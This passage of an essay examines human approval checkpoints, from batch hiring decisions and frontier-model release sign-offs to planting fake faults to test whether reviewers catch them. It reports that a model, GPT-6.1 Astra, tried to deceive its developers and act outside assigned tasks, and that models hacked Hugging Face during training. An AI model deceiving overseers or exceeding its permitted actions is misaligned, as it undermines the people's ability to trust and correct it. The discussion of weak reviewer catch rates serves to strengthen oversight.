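This supports having someone sign one summary of the batch rather than approve 500 decisions individually with as little scrutiny as Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each. The summary should show rejection rates for different groups and the results of a fully reviewed random sample. The employer should also tell applicants that software made the decision, and keep the legal protections in place. The regulator similarly lets employers either review every candidate properly or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

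### Releasing a frontier model

Even when frontier developers move quickly, they decide on releases far less often than a programmer gives approvals. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls OpenAI's pace "breakneck". The company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. An executive who signs off on releases a few times a month can read the main test results each time and has the power to stop a launch.

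OpenAI has used that power. It confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Gangwar reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to act outside its assigned tasks. In August, the company had only paused parts of its work on Astra and said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Because the refusal followed tests that found specific faults, it is evidence for the value of real review, but not for the value of approval without it. The refusal may also deter staff from hiding a bad result, because they have seen that the company will cancel a launch.

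The signature can deter only insiders, such as a manager who might conceal a failed test to meet a launch date. Criminals who plan to use a model after its release don't care who signed for it. If insiders' misconduct causes 10% of the expected harm and the signature deters 30% of it, the signature prevents 3% of the harm, and a 3.1% rise in use cancels the benefit. Official approval could easily increase use by more than that by reassuring customers.

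So the case for a release sign-off must depend mainly on accountability, records and dissent, and on the size of the possible losses. If a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 100 billion loss, making that loss 1% less likely is worth 1 million, far more than an executive's time costs. But if the company then skips an outside evaluation that would have made the loss 5% less likely, it gives up 5 million to gain 1 million.

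A signature at public release can also come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, since a model can do harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while the company was still training them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* therefore proposes an earlier checkpoint. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

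Under that proposal, several senior leaders would review the safety case and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Leaders responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically, so inattention would stop it.

Several vetoes are better than one only if the leaders don't rely on each other. If three leaders would each independently stop a dangerous run 30% of the time, together they would stop 66% of dangerous runs. If each one relaxes because of the other two and stops only 11%, together they do no better than a single careful leader. Asking each leader for a written judgement before they see the others' would help prevent this.

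Governments can bring in a signer who doesn't profit from the launch. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Screening customers could deter outside misuse, which a single release signature can't do. But it also turns one decision into hundreds, and officials may end up approving customers as hastily as programmers approve commands.

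### Planting faults to find an empty checkpoint

Airports routinely test whether their checkpoints work. Many use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted items. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The planted images also help screeners stay alert, because threats appear more often, and screeners learn at once what they missed.

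The 88% is far above the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, but searching bags is a screener's whole job, and screeners have training and regular practice with planted threats. This suggests that people can keep catching rare faults in repetitive work if their organisation gives them enough time, training and practice. A company that only adds an "approve" button is unlikely to get similar results.

Planted faults have to look real, because screeners who learn to spot fake images may score well without being good at finding real weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the airport's images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags.

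A few planted faults can be enough to show that a checkpoint catches very little. A reviewer who catches half of all faults has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row. If a reviewer misses 20 out of 20, the true catch rate is very likely below 14%. Measuring a catch rate precisely takes many more planted faults. Anthropic's 1,053 planted commands were enough to estimate its testers' catch rate to within about two percentage points.

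Auditors can test a whole approval process in the same way. Bagdoyan (2025), in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, describes how the US Government Accountability Office invented applicants for subsidised health insurance. The federal insurance marketplace approved all four applications submitted in October 2024, though the office never sent the documents requested for some of them. Of 20 fictitious applicants for 2025, 18 still had coverage in September 2025. The test can't show how common real fraud is or whether a person or a computer was at fault. Similar tests from 2014 to 2016 had similar results, so exposing a weak checkpoint doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it.

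Organisations can also look for warning signs in ordinary records. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often it is wrong, and comparing their median review time with the time available for each decision. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from a small number of cases. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that a reviewer's first 50 cases contain no errors. After 1,000 cases without an override, there is good reason to suspect that the reviewer isn't reviewing.

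ICO's *Human review* suggests logging overrides and the reasons for them, and running "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. An employer could add a fictional applicant who is clearly qualified but has a red score, then see whether the manager notices. Employers should plant errors where reviewers are least likely to look, because a test that used only green candidates would make the hiring managers seem careful even if they overlooked qualified red ones.

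Planting faults may lead reviewers to dismiss a real danger as another test, so they should have to respond to every suspicious item as if it were real. The organisation must also make sure that approving a planted item causes no harm. Anthropic's vendor did this by changing only the text on the screen.

Release decisions are too rare for regular planted tests, but a developer can rehearse them. It could give the signers a realistic safety report with a serious failure described in an appendix, and see whether anyone asks about it before approving the launch. Signers also depend on the staff who test the model, so the developer could train a small model with a known dangerous flaw and see whether those staff find it. Someone outside the testing team should choose the flaw and keep it secret until the team has submitted its report.
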